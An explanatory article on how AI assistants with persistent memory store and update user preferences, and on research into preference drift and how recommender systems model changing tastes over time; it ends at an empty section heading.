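# Stale, current and forecast user preferences in assistants with persistent memory

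## What an assistant with persistent memory stores about a user

Persistent memory is information about a user that an AI assistant keeps and uses across separate conversations. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all have it. It saves users from repeating themselves. For example, a user who has said once that she doesn't eat meat can ask for a recipe three weeks later and get a meatless one.

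An assistant's persistent memory includes stored preferences, which are records of what the user wants. The user stated some of these, and the system inferred others. People change their minds, move house and take up running, but the record stays the same unless something updates it. A stale preference is a stored preference that no longer matches what the user wants.

Suppose a user tells her assistant in January that she has become a vegetarian and wants only vegetarian suggestions from now on. In June she asks it for a restaurant that does good lamb, and in the same conversation asks it to choose and book somewhere for her birthday in December. The January remark is a standing instruction, something she said earlier and meant to apply to later occasions. Her request for lamb is a present request, something she asks for now. If the system estimates that she has gone back to eating meat,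 that is an inferred preference, an estimate of what she wants now but has not said. For December the assistant has only a forecast preference, an estimate of what she will want then.

The instruction, the request and the forecast conflict, and each has a weakness. The instruction is explicit but five months old. The request is recent, but the lamb may be for a visiting uncle, or it may be the kind of lapse she gave the instruction to prevent. The forecast is a guess based on the other two and whatever else is in memory, and she has never confirmed it.

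### How a remark reaches an answer

A language model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. It produces each reply from the text it receives for that reply, which engineers call its context. An assistant with persistent memory therefore saves text and puts it back into the context later. OpenClaw, an open personal agent, keeps its memory in ordinary text files. Its *Memory overview* states that "there is no hidden state" and that the model remembers only what is saved to disk.

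In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how ChatGPT saves memories, using the records of 80 users who had obtained their data under European data-protection law and donated it. When something in a message looked useful for future conversations, the model called a tool named "bio" with a short text, which the system saved as an entry. The records held 2,050 entries. In the conversations that produced them, about one user message in eleven led to an entry.

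Users had asked for only 4% of these entries, so the system initiated nearly all of them. Dash and colleagues counted requests by searching the messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget", which will miss requests phrased another way, but the true share would have to be many times larger to change that conclusion. The entries were mostly accurate when written, with 84% directly grounded in what the user had said, but they can become outdated within months. OpenAI's policy, as the same study summarises it, is to leave out short-lived facts, but nobody can know at the time whether a new diet, for example, will last.

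OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, which introduced the feature, explained that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations", so an entry outlives the chat it came from. The entry can also lose its context. For example, the assistant may keep only "User is vegetarian" from a conversation in which the user said she was trying the diet for a month because her sister had dared her to.

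A memory soon holds more than is useful for any one reply, so the system has to select what to use in the retrieval step. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for relevant context when that is likely to improve the answer, rather than searching a user's whole history for every response. Android Authority (2026) reported that Gemini's system similarly passes only the most relevant personal details to the model instead of loading everything.

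Finally, the system places the selected text in the context, next to the user's new message. The model then has to produce one reply from both the January diet and the June request for lamb. Stored text can also affect a web search made before the reply. ChatGPT may use remembered details to write the query, and OpenAI gives dietary preferences in a restaurant search as an example. For the user who wants lamb, a query containing the word "vegetarian" would remove most of the suitable restaurants from the results.

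### Statements, inferences and permissions

OpenAI's explanation of its settings, *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, separates details that users explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember from information it takes out of past chats. If a user once mentioned liking Thai food, the system may take this into account when she asks what to have for lunch. The preference for a Thai lunch is still inferred, because she said only that she liked the food and the system assumed that this should affect her choice of lunch.

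The two kinds are less distinct in practice than the settings suggest. According to the longer help page, saved memories also include context that ChatGPT considers useful and saves without being asked, and these made up the overwhelming majority in the donated records. An entry on the "saved" list is therefore weak evidence that the user meant it to last. Some entries also record much more than tastes. Dash and colleagues used another language model to classify the entries, 52% of which it labeled as containing psychological information. They quote one about a user's fear of failure in major career decisions. A system could easily infer from that entry a preference for cautious advice, which the user may never have requested.

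What an entry is about matters as much as where it came from. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company's announcement of its 2026 memory system, lists three forms that preferences take:

- instructions on how to respond, such as not bringing up Stan again;
- personal preferences or constraints, such as being vegetarian;
- implicit preferences, such as living near San Francisco, which makes local suggestions relevant.

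The last of these is a fact that affects what the user wants. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* also mixes facts and preferences. Its examples of things to save include a request to always give vegetarian recipes and a reminder that the user doesn't own a car. The distinction matters when an entry is in doubt. Car ownership is a matter of record, so a system with access to the user's email might be able to check it, but only the user can say whether she still wants vegetarian recipes.

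Assistants also store permissions, which carry more risk than facts or tastes. For example, "You may reorder the coffee when it runs out" authorises the assistant to act. OpenClaw's documentation advises agents to record permissions more carefully than ordinary notes, and to state under what condition each one applies, when it expires and who gave it. It also warns that memory "does not enforce policy". A spending limit stored in memory is only text that the model reads, so a hard limit has to come from approval settings outside the memory.

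### ChatGPT from 2024 to 2026

ChatGPT's memory has gone through three designs in a little over two years. The first, saved memories, launched in April 2024. It wrote entries only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, typically an instruction such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". Dash and colleagues found few such requests, so the cues cannot all have been commands. OpenAI now compares using saved memories to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else, and concedes that the notes tended to go stale.

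In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that it calls dreaming. The process goes through a user's chat history and works out from many conversations what the memory should contain, without waiting for a cue. It can pick up things the user mentioned only in passing. For a year it ran alongside saved memories because, by OpenAI's account, it was never good enough to be used alone.

The current architecture, which is built on dreaming, followed in June 2026. *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported the release on 4 June. The system now keeps a prose profile under headings such as work, hobbies and travel instead of a list of separate facts, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. The system also updates the profile as time passes. In OpenAI's example, again the Singapore trip, the memory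 changes from "You're going to Singapore in July" before the trip to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" afterwards.

OpenAI gives an example of what happens when the memory is not rewritten. A user who is back home in California asks for take-out that is still open tonight. Using the stale entry, ChatGPT gives the time as about 5:19 on Sunday morning in Singapore and recommends places there that are open 24 hours. With the updated memory, it lists restaurants near the user's home.

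This is a real improvement, and OpenAI reports gains on its own tests of it, but a trip is an easy case because it has a date. Once July is over, the date alone shows that the entry needs a new tense. The January diet has no such date, so a background process can revise it only if later conversations contain evidence that the user's diet has changed. One request for lamb is some evidence, but the uncle's visit would explain it equally well.

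The same announcement also shows how much stored preferences can shape an answer, even when the user doesn't mention them. In another version of the Singapore example, someone asks for help with a few free days after a work trip. ChatGPT plans the days around the user's stored preferences for wildlife photography, strong air conditioning and quiet dinners. It ranks the city's hawker centres, open food halls popular with visitors, last of five suggestions because the user dislikes cramped seating when alone. This is good advice if the dislike is current, but if it comes from a remark about one bad evening two years ago, the ranking steers the user away from places they might now enjoy. ChatGPT does give its reason, so a user who no longer minds cramped seating can object.

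Continual rewriting is a problem for people who want an entry to stay the same. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's own forum, one user describes having treated saved memories as a "lightweight configuration layer" and calls the change really disruptive. This is only one complaint, but OpenAI does state that information from chat history, unlike an explicit saved memory, can change as the system updates what is most useful to remember. Users can go back to the older list where that option exists, or put a rule into custom instructions, a separate field for direct guidance to the model. The same sentence about vegetarian food can therefore be a fixed rule or a revisable observation, depending on where it is stored, and many users probably don't know which one they have chosen.

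### Claude, Gemini and an open agent

Anthropic replaced Claude's memory design in 2026. The older version summarised a user's chats into a single synthesis and refreshed it every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes the newer version, which saves separate topics during the conversation, so if a user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude has the new date in the next chat. Each project has its own memory. On paid plans, Claude can also search old conversations using retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up relevant passages and adds them to the model's context.

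By default, Claude does not store sensitive subjects, including health and religious belief. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, gives a gluten allergy as its example of something Claude will remember only after the user turns sensitive topics on. Whether Claude keeps the January diet may therefore depend on the reason the user gave for it. Claude would presumably store a vegetarian diet chosen for taste, but a user who is vegetarian for religious reasons might have to mention it again.

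Gemini stores an archive of saved chats and a profile that it builds from them (Engadget, *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you*). Users can also add items by hand. With the user's consent, a feature named Personal Intelligence lets Gemini draw on Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube history, including insights derived from the photos. Gemini can therefore pick up a preference from a video the user watched, even if she never told the assistant about it. In November 2026 Google began showing paying users in the United States an editable summary of what Gemini stores about them (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*).

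OpenClaw stores stable preferences in one file, other lasting facts and decisions in a second, and daily notes in a series of dated files. The first two files load at the start of every session. When the user starts afresh, today's and yesterday's notes also load, but the agent has to search for older ones. A background process called dreaming adds material from the daily notes to long-term memory if it passes several thresholds, including one for how often the agent has recalled it.

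In OpenClaw, the agent is supposed to write entries in the preference file as present-tense commands without dates, and to replace a command when the preference changes rather than add a contradictory one. This keeps the file short and consistent, but the model starts each session with a command like "suggest vegetarian restaurants" and no indication of whether it is two days or two years old. The dated notes keep the history, but the agent has to search them to find it.

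### Why the problem grows

An assistant's memory of a user becomes inaccurate mainly through age. Little in a week-old memory could have changed, but a two-year-old one contains details of finished projects, former addresses and abandoned diets, and the user has forgotten much of what she told it. OpenAI says it built its 2026 system for "multi-year time horizons". Switching to another product no longer guarantees a clean start, because Google's *Make the switch* invites people to have their old assistant summarize their preferences and to paste the summary into Gemini, and Claude offers a similar import. The new assistant receives a summary of old records, possibly without the conversations that would show how old they are or how firmly the user meant them.

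Assistants have also begun to act on users' behalf. If an assistant suggests the wrong restaurants, the user can see the mistake and ask again within seconds. But if in June it books a table for eight in December, based on a remark she made in January, she may not notice the mistake until she is at the restaurant. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for carrying out tasks, now shares Claude's chat memory. Anthropic presents this as an advantage because the agent already has months of context, so users can hand over a job without briefing it again. It is an advantage, but the briefing was also when the user would have said what she wants now. Without it, the agent has to rely more on what she said before.

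## What makes a stored preference out of date

A stored preference can mislead an assistant in at least seven ways, and the passage of time causes only some of them. These problems need different fixes. For example, an assistant that deletes a record it should only have paused loses accurate information about the user.

| What went wrong | Example | What to do with the record |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | The user wanted cafés near a conference in Lisbon, and the conference ended on Friday. | Close it. There is no need to ask. |
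| Suspended | A keen cyclist who likes weekend route suggestions has broken her leg. | Stop using it, but keep it for when she recovers. |
| Replaced | A user who liked late dinners has had a baby and now wants to eat at six. | Store the new preference, retire the old one and look at related records. |
| Drifted | A user who once asked for very spicy recipes has chosen milder ones for a year. | Trust it less and give more weight to recent choices. |
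| Never stable | Asked about seats, a user with no real view said "window". | Don't treat it as a preference. Offer the choice each time. |
| Wrongly inferred | A user bought baby clothes for a colleague, and the system decided she wanted parenting advice. | Delete it, along with anything the system concluded from it. |
| Out of place | A user who likes jokes in replies wants help with a condolence letter. | Keep it, leave it out of the letter and note where it applies. |

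Only the expired, replaced and drifted records are stale in the strict sense, because they once matched what the user wanted and no longer do. The cyclist still wants to cycle, and the letter writer still likes jokes on other days. The records about the window seat and the parenting advice never matched a lasting preference.

Suspension and replacement are easy to confuse because both can start with an event that the user mentions in passing. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether assistants notice changed preferences, describes a user who likes Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, after which she prefers direct frameworks. Her new job isn't temporary like a broken leg, so the assistant should adopt the new style. A cyclist with a broken leg will probably want her cycling routes again in spring. But if she takes up swimming during her recovery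 and never goes back to cycling, her old preference has been replaced, and there may be no second event to mark the change.

When a new preference replaces an old one, the change often affects several records. Li and colleagues built simulated users for their test, linking dietary preferences to restaurant choices and restaurant choices to plans for social outings. If a user became vegetarian and the assistant updated only the record of her diet, it would keep suggesting steakhouses for her birthday.

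No single event marks drift. The user with the spicy recipes never announced a change, and each mild dish could have been an exception, so only a run of choices reveals the change. Choices made just after a new experience can also mislead. In experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had just shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human for the next time. The researchers asked for this choice immediately afterwards and warn that the shift may be a recency effect rather than a durable change.

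The "never stable" row is included because people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found one person who rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. That person probably had no preference to store. They distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. One rater gave a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 points one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A constructed preference does reflect something the person cares about, so it may be worth keeping as a note that is given little weight.

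The user who became a vegetarian in January and asked for lamb in June could fit almost any row of the table. Perhaps she was trying the diet for a month, and the preference expired in February. She may have changed her diet because of a new partner's cooking, or gradually gone back to eating meat. The system may have recorded a passing remark as a lasting preference. Or she may still be vegetarian and be booking for her uncle, in which case the record is correct but doesn't apply to his dinner. Her request is the same in every case, but the right response ranges from deleting the record to leaving it alone.

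An assistant could choose better between these explanations if it knew how common each one was, but the available studies measure only how often people's answers change.

### After a life event

Li and colleagues wanted their simulated users to change at a realistic rate, so they followed 160 people for 13 weeks. In each of seven surveys, about two weeks apart, participants rated 52 everyday preferences about matters such as food, daily rhythms and risk on a seven-point scale. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, and chose and rated six preferences it might affect. In the next survey, they reported whether the experience had happened and rated the same six preferences again.

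The main result covers 470 planned events that had taken place or were under way and had all six ratings at both surveys. After 17.5% of them (95% confidence interval 13.2 to 21.9%), two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points, enough to take someone from neutral to the end of the scale. The estimate of how often life events change preferences depends heavily on this threshold. It is 69.6% with a threshold of one point and 6.6% with four points.

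The 17.5% figure is the rate of large rating changes after an event, and the events may have caused only some of those changes. Some ratings would have moved anyway, because people don't give exactly the same answer every time. Li and colleagues don't compare the figure with how much ratings move when no event occurs. They left delayed and cancelled events out of the estimate and report no equivalent figure for them.

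By a rough calculation, if each of the six ratings had an independent 13% chance of moving three points for no particular reason, between two and five of them would move in about 17.5% of cases, which is the entire result. In the events that counted as a change, 2.6 ratings moved on average, slightly more than the 2.2 or so expected from independent noise. The events may be responsible for the difference, but so may a few participants who answered carelessly. A 13% rate of accidental three-point jumps does seem high, so some of the movement is probably real, but the published figures aren't enough to tell how much.

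The released data include 960 reports of whether a planned event happened, so anyone should be able to run the same count on the cancelled events. If large changes are nearly as common after a cancelled holiday as after a real one, we can learn very little about life events from the 17.5% figure.

Other features of the study limit how far its results apply to users in general. Participants picked the six preferences because the event might affect them, so the rate is probably lower for preferences chosen at random. However, events that people don't usually plan, such as a diagnosis or a redundancy, may change preferences more than a planned new experience does. The sample was also young and educated. All but one of the 160 participants were under 40, and their tastes may be less settled than those of older people. A bachelor's degree was the qualification reported by 140 of them, and another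 18 reported a master's. Data annotation or AI training employed 139, so many of them probably rate things for a living.

Even if the figure is taken at face value, more than four in five events did not produce this pattern of large changes. If a user mentions a new job, the assistant has reason to doubt a few related records, but discarding every stored preference would be a mistake.

### When a changed answer is noise

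People contradict themselves even when little time has passed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including the number of child dependents, years on the waiting list and life years to be gained. Each session contained 60 choices. The same six cases each appeared twice in every session, with the features and the patients' positions shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them.

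The analysis covers the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, over at most two weeks. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated case about 6 to 20% of the time. They did so least often when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and more often when the features were more evenly divided.

A changed answer doesn't have to mean a changed mind, and the standard model of such choices, which Keswani and colleagues use, makes it clear why. The model gives each feature F a weight β that represents how much it matters to the person, and adds up the differences between patients A and B:

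$$\ln\frac{P(\text{choose A})}{P(\text{choose B})}=\sum_F \beta_F\,(A_F-B_F)$$

If the sum is close to zero, the person chooses A about half the time, even though none of the weights has changed. Someone with a clear preference will also contradict herself sometimes. If she chooses A with a probability of 90%, two of her answers to the same question will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If a user prefers Thai food to Italian on nine nights out of ten, an assistant that treated every Italian dinner as a change of taste would rewrite her record about every ten days.

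Not all of the instability was noise, however. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, and found that agreement between the models fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). Many participants came to rely more heavily on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, in which case a system should ignore the change, or they may have been working out what they thought, in which case their later answers are the better guide. The choices would look the same either way, so the researchers argue for collecting people's reasons too. An assistant has an advantage over the study because its users often give reasons without being asked.

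The study also found that people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable were harder to predict than people who were stable on both. A model trained on a single person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's choices together, though that model was less accurate for every group. Among the unstable respondents, errors also grew with distance from the training data in three of four tests. Constant random noise would make prediction equally hard at any distance, so these people's answers seem to have shifted as well as varied randomly.

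The study is better evidence about noise than about lasting change, because it covers only days and its authors expect larger changes over longer periods. Its participants were also laypeople judging hypothetical cases. Many had probably never thought about who should get a kidney, so they may waver more than someone asked what she likes for breakfast.

### Over months and years

Over longer periods it gets harder to tell change from noise. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) went back to 530 people two years after they had rated chatbot replies, and had them compare several models without knowing which was which. A model tuned to each person's own old ratings did only slightly better than one tuned to everyone's pooled ratings. Some people's tastes may have changed. The old ratings may also have been a poor guide from the start, since the "Hello" ratings of 10, 50 and 100 come from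 the same dataset. Or most people may have wanted much the same thing.

Slower change matters to doctors because patients record treatment wishes that others may have to follow much later. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviews 25 studies covering 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. Earlier reviews had found such preferences stable, but they relied on studies that asked patients only twice, a short time apart.

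Part of this disagreement may arise because the review counts any patient who changed at least once, and patients have more chances to give a different answer when researchers ask more often. If each patient has a fixed 90% chance of choosing a particular option, 18% of patients will appear to change when asked twice, and 52% when asked seven times, the most in any of the reviewed studies.

The review's analysis fits this explanation fairly well. Among the 15 good-quality studies, the share of patients whose preferences changed was about 7 percentage points higher with each additional assessment, while the length of follow-up made no detectable difference. If preferences had been drifting steadily, longer follow-up should have found more change. The length of follow-up could still matter, because there were so few studies, and Murali and colleagues call these results exploratory.

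Individual studies linked some of the changes to a recent hospital stay, psychological distress and how well patients understood their prognosis. A preference that came with distress can pass when the distress does. Murali and colleagues mention an older study that asked terminally ill patients about their will to live every 12 hours and found that it fluctuated with their health and emotional state. A record made on a bad day could be misleading a day later, but it would also be wrong to conclude that the patient had permanently changed her mind.

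Some preferences are also more stable than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* reports on frail older people who rated the importance of six preferences over 24 weeks. Five, including comfort and independence, stayed stable for at least 80% of participants, but the importance of extending life stayed stable for only 61%. Participants also answered "don't know" more often about extending life than about the other preferences (8%, against 3% overall), so some may never have had a settled view. The group average would have hidden most of this instability. The share of participants who rated extending life as important fell from 43% to 32% and then rose to 39%, a small change given that 39% of individuals had unstable ratings.

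Seriously ill patients face changes in health that most users of an assistant do not, so these percentages won't carry over to preferences about restaurants or writing style. But people's answers can change even when the decision is important. An assistant that assumed one rate of change for everything it stores about a user would be wrong about some of it.

### From one situation to another

People can want different things in different situations without having changed. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who sends two emails asking for guidance, one in a panic and one full of confidence. A good professor would reassure him before answering the panicked email, but go straight to the question in the confident one.

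To measure this kind of variation, they took three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users, each post from a different community. A language model then answered psychological questionnaires as if it were the author of the post, which produced scores on 26 dimensions of personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk. Harry and colleagues treat each score as the sum of three parts:

$$\psi_{u,c}=\tau_u+\sigma_{u,c}+\epsilon_{u,c}$$

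Here τ is the user's stable trait, σ is her state in a particular context, and ε is measurement error. Between 72 and 74% of the variance was within persons, and the rest was between them.

This result is less dramatic than it sounds, because the larger share contains both σ and ε. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) notes that the calculation does not remove measurement noise. Harry and colleagues argue that noise can't explain the result, since all 26 dimensions and two methods of extracting features from the posts gave nearly the same split. However, the two methods hardly agreed on individual dimensions (average correlation 0.06), though they agreed much better on the overall shape of a profile (0.71). Some of the variation is probably real, but a large part could be error. The study also compares contexts rather than dates, so it can't show how quickly anyone changes.

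A stored preference can seem out of date when the user still holds it but it doesn't apply to the current situation. Suppose a student who is stuck sends an assistant a panicked email, and the assistant stores "wants reassurance". If he isn't stuck when he next writes, the assistant will still pad its reply with reassurance, and his impatience will look like evidence that his preference has changed. If the assistant then changes the record to "wants direct answers", it will get his next panicked email wrong. Both records leave out the situation, whereas "wants reassurance when stuck" would have been right for both kinds of email.

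## How recommender systems model drifting tastes

The student's assistant had only one panicked email to work from. A recommender system, which chooses the films, products or videos a site shows each person, often has hundreds of ratings or clicks from a single user. Designers of these systems can therefore measure changes in taste that an assistant could only guess at, and they have worked on how to model them for about twenty years.

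A recommender predicts how a user will respond to something she hasn't tried yet. Older systems usually predicted a rating out of five, while newer ones more often predict which item she will click on or buy next. Both kinds learn from her past behaviour and other users' behaviour.

The simplest way to predict a user's rating for an item is to average their past ratings for similar items, but this works badly once their tastes change. Ding and Li (2005), in *Time Weight Collaborative Filtering*, give the example of a man who liked thrillers three years ago and gave *The 39 Steps* five stars. He has since gone off them, and last month he gave *The Bourne Identity* two. The average is 3.5, which is too high now that he dislikes thrillers. The average also changes slowly. If he had given five stars to fifty thrillers, he would have to give two stars to another fifty just to bring it down to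 3.5.

### Time windows and decay

One solution is a time window, where the system uses only the ratings from, say, the last 90 days. It adapts quickly, but most people rate few items, and a window leaves the system with even fewer. Ding and Li kept all the ratings and applied decay, so that older ones count for less. Their prediction of user u's rating for item i is a weighted average:

$$\hat r_{ui}=\frac{\sum_j r_{uj}\,s_{ij}\,e^{-\lambda a_{uj}}}{\sum_j s_{ij}\,e^{-\lambda a_{uj}}}$$

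Here r is the rating the user gave to an earlier item j, s is the similarity between items i and j, a is the age of the rating in days, and λ sets how fast old ratings lose weight. The system computes the similarities from many users' ratings.

Ding and Li set the decay rate λ to 1/T₀ and call T₀ the half-life. This is an error, because a rating of age T₀ then has 37% of its original weight rather than half. If T₀ is 100 days, the weight halves after 69 days.

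Because some tastes last longer than others, Ding and Li chose a separate T₀ for each user and each cluster of similar items. They hid one known rating at a time, tried several values of T₀, and kept the value that best predicted the hidden ratings.

This beat the undecayed version in every reported configuration, though sometimes only slightly. On a sample of the GroupLens film ratings with 200 training users, the mean error fell from 0.851 stars to 0.789, but a fixed T₀ of 10 days did much better, at 0.717. With 30 training users, the order was reversed, and the slowest decay tested (200 days) was the best. Adding training users doesn't change how quickly anyone's tastes change, so the best decay rate in a test like this isn't a reliable measure of how fast tastes drift.

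### User terms that change over time

Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, took a different approach. Instead of weighting old ratings down, he built a model of how each user had changed over the whole period. His data came from Netflix and contained more than 100 million dated ratings of 17,770 films. The model, timeSVD++, predicts user u's rating of film i on day t as

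$$\hat r_{ui}(t)=\mu+b_i(t)+b_u(t)+q_i^{\top}\Big(p_u(t)+|R(u)|^{-1/2}\sum_{j\in R(u)}y_j\Big)$$

The symbols mean the following:

- μ is the average of all ratings.
- b_i(t) is how far above or below average people rate the film at that time. It has a fixed part and a part that changes about every ten weeks.
- b_u(t) is how generous the user is with stars on that day.
- q_i is a list of numbers, called factors, that describes the film. One factor might separate comedy from drama, though many have no obvious meaning.
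- p_u(t) is a list of the same length for how much the user likes each factor on that day. The symbol ⊤ means that the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.
- R(u) is the set of films the user has rated, and |R(u)| is their number.
- y_j is a second list of factors for each film in that set. It lets the model learn from her decision to rate a film at all, whatever score she gave it.

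Koren illustrates the first three terms with a user named Joe and the film *Titanic*. If the average rating is 3.7, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above average, and Joe rates films 0.3 below average, the prediction is 3.9 before accounting for Joe's taste in films.

The user's generosity changes over time as follows:

$$b_u(t)=b_u+\alpha_u\,\mathrm{dev}_u(t)+b_{u,t},\qquad \mathrm{dev}_u(t)=\mathrm{sign}(t-t_u)\,|t-t_u|^{0.4}$$

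The first part, b_u, is her usual level. The second is gradual drift, where t_u is the average date of her ratings and α_u is the speed and direction of the change. The last, b_{u,t}, applies to a single day, when she might be in a bad mood or someone else in the household might be using her account. Each entry in p_u(t) has the same three parts.

The system can't know the one-day term for a future day, so it sets the term to zero. Koren explains in the *Communications of the ACM* version of *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* that the term is still useful because it keeps odd days in the past from distorting the estimate of what a user likes in general. He doesn't try to predict how a user's tastes will change, which he considers "seemingly too difficult". The model therefore produces something close to an inferred preference, and it would be little help in predicting what someone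 will want for a birthday in December.

Koren measured accuracy by root mean square error, which is expressed in stars and gives more weight to large errors. Each user's test ratings all came later than their training ratings.

| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Averages for films and users, with no changes over time | 0.9799 |
| The same, with changes in films' popularity | 0.9771 |
| The same, with gradual drift in users' generosity | 0.9731 |
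| The same, with one-day effects | 0.9605 |
| Cinematch, Netflix's own system | 0.9514 |
| SVD, with 200 fixed factors for taste | 0.9009 |
| SVD++, which also uses the choice of films to rate | 0.8911 |
| timeSVD++ | 0.8799 |

Small differences like these matter because the range of results was narrow. The winners of the Netflix contest needed almost three years to reach 0.8554 on its million-rating test set. Adding time to SVD++ helped more than moving from SVD to SVD++, and timeSVD++ with only 10 factors (0.8971) beat SVD with 200.

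The table is weaker evidence of drifting tastes than it appears. In the four simple models, one-day effects account for about two-thirds of the total improvement, and gradual user drift for about a fifth. That drift is in how generously people rate films, not in which films they like. timeSVD++ extends SVD++ by letting both generosity and taste change over time, so comparing the two models can't show how much of the gain came from taste. The meaning of the stars may also have changed. Average ratings jumped from about 3.4 to above 3.6 in early 2004, and Koren suggests that a change in the labels on the stars could be partly responsible.

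### Long-term and short-term interest

Many newer recommenders read a user's actions in order, much as a language model reads words, and predict the next one. These sequence models adapt quickly to what someone is doing now. A shopper who has just looked at three red dresses will see more red dresses, but the recommendations may no longer reflect that she has bought mostly premium brands for the past year.

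In *Long-Term Embeddings for Balanced Personalization*, Dzhoha and Malykh (2026) gave a recommender model at Zalando, an online fashion retailer, 360 days of user history instead of 60. Accuracy barely improved after the first two months, while training took at least five times as long. They then kept the user's last 100 actions from the past 60 days and replaced the older history with a single summary, made by averaging numerical descriptions of the items she interacted with between 60 days and a year ago. The model reads this summary first, so it can interpret each recent action in light of her longer-term taste.

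In a live test on millions of users, the summary raised engagement, such as adding items to a basket or wishlist, by 1.16% among people browsing (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.53%). Among people using search, the estimate was only 0.15%, and the interval included zero. Dzhoha and Malykh suggest this is because a typed query already specifies what the shopper wants, so her usual style matters less.

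Another way to use a long history is to search it. *MUSE* (2025), a system for adverts on the Chinese shopping site Taobao, first searches up to 100,000 of a user's past actions for those relevant to the item being ranked. A second stage then models only those actions in detail. This would suit the cyclist with the broken leg, because an old interest in cycling would have little effect until the system had a bicycle to rank.

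### One set of ratings, five predictions

Suppose a user gave six thrillers five stars each 300 days ago. Yesterday she gave several comedies one star less than usual, and in the evening she gave two more thrillers two stars each. How will she rate another thriller today if it is equally similar to all eight?

| Method | Calculation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (6 × 5 + 2 × 2) / 8 | 4.25 |
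| 90-day window | Only the two recent ratings count | 2.0 |
| Decay, with a true half-life of 300 days | (3 × 5 + 2 × 2) / 5 | 3.8 |
| User terms that change over time | 5, minus 2 for drift | 3.0 |
| Long-term and short-term interest, weighted equally | (5 + 2) / 2 | 3.5 |

With decay, each old rating has half its original weight, so the six count as three. The model with changing user terms attributes one star of yesterday's drop to the evening, because the comedies fell by a star too. It attributes the other two stars to drift, and the one-day effect no longer applies today. A full timeSVD++ would also use other people's ratings and probably predict a smaller drop, because its training penalises large changes. Real sequence models learn how to balance the two kinds of interest and usually rank items instead of predicting stars.

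The settings matter as much as the method. With a half-life of 100 days instead of 300, decay predicts 2.8. Even the plain average may be too low if the user was just in a bad mood, but the window is about right if she is tired of thrillers. Designers can't tell which is true from the eight ratings, so they compare the methods on ratings that users give later.

### Why old ratings were still useful

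Koren tried many rates of exponential decay on the Netflix data and got the best accuracy with "no decay at all". This is surprising because his own models show users changing. But an old rating can be useful in two ways, and only one depends on the user staying the same.

A user's five-star ratings of two science-fiction films in the same week of 2001 are evidence that the films appeal to the same people. The ratings remain good evidence even if she now watches only comedies. A system that gives old ratings less weight in training loses information about the films that would have helped it make predictions for other users.

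Old ratings also reduce noise in the estimate of the user's own taste. Suppose a user's ratings of thrillers typically vary by one star around her true opinion. The average of four recent ratings will be off by about half a star. Adding twelve older ratings cuts this random error to a quarter of a star, but introduces another error if her taste has changed. The older ratings still improve the estimate unless her taste has moved by more than about 0.6 stars.

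Koren did use decay in a second model, which predicts from similar films. In that model, the influence of an old rating on the current prediction fades at a rate learned for each user, but every rating has equal weight in training. The model's error fell from 0.9002 to 0.8885, although the new version also had time-dependent averages, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to decay. Ding and Li also apply decay only when they make the prediction and calculate the similarities between items from ratings at full weight, so the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

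Koren gives no error figures for the experiments with decay in training, and his data end in 2005. Later results mostly agree with his. Dzhoha and Malykh found that a plain average of the older history improved their accuracy score by 1.31%, against 0.87% for an average weighted towards recent actions. They suspect this is because the model already gets recent behaviour from its other input. In *Sliding Window Training* (2024), a model trained on older stretches of users' histories as well as recent ones beat a model trained on a fixed recent window. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data for Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that accuracy usually kept rising with more data across 11 public datasets, but it tested the amount of data, not its age. Ding and Li's result with the 10-day setting shows that strong decay at prediction time can sometimes work better.

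### How much people drift on real platforms

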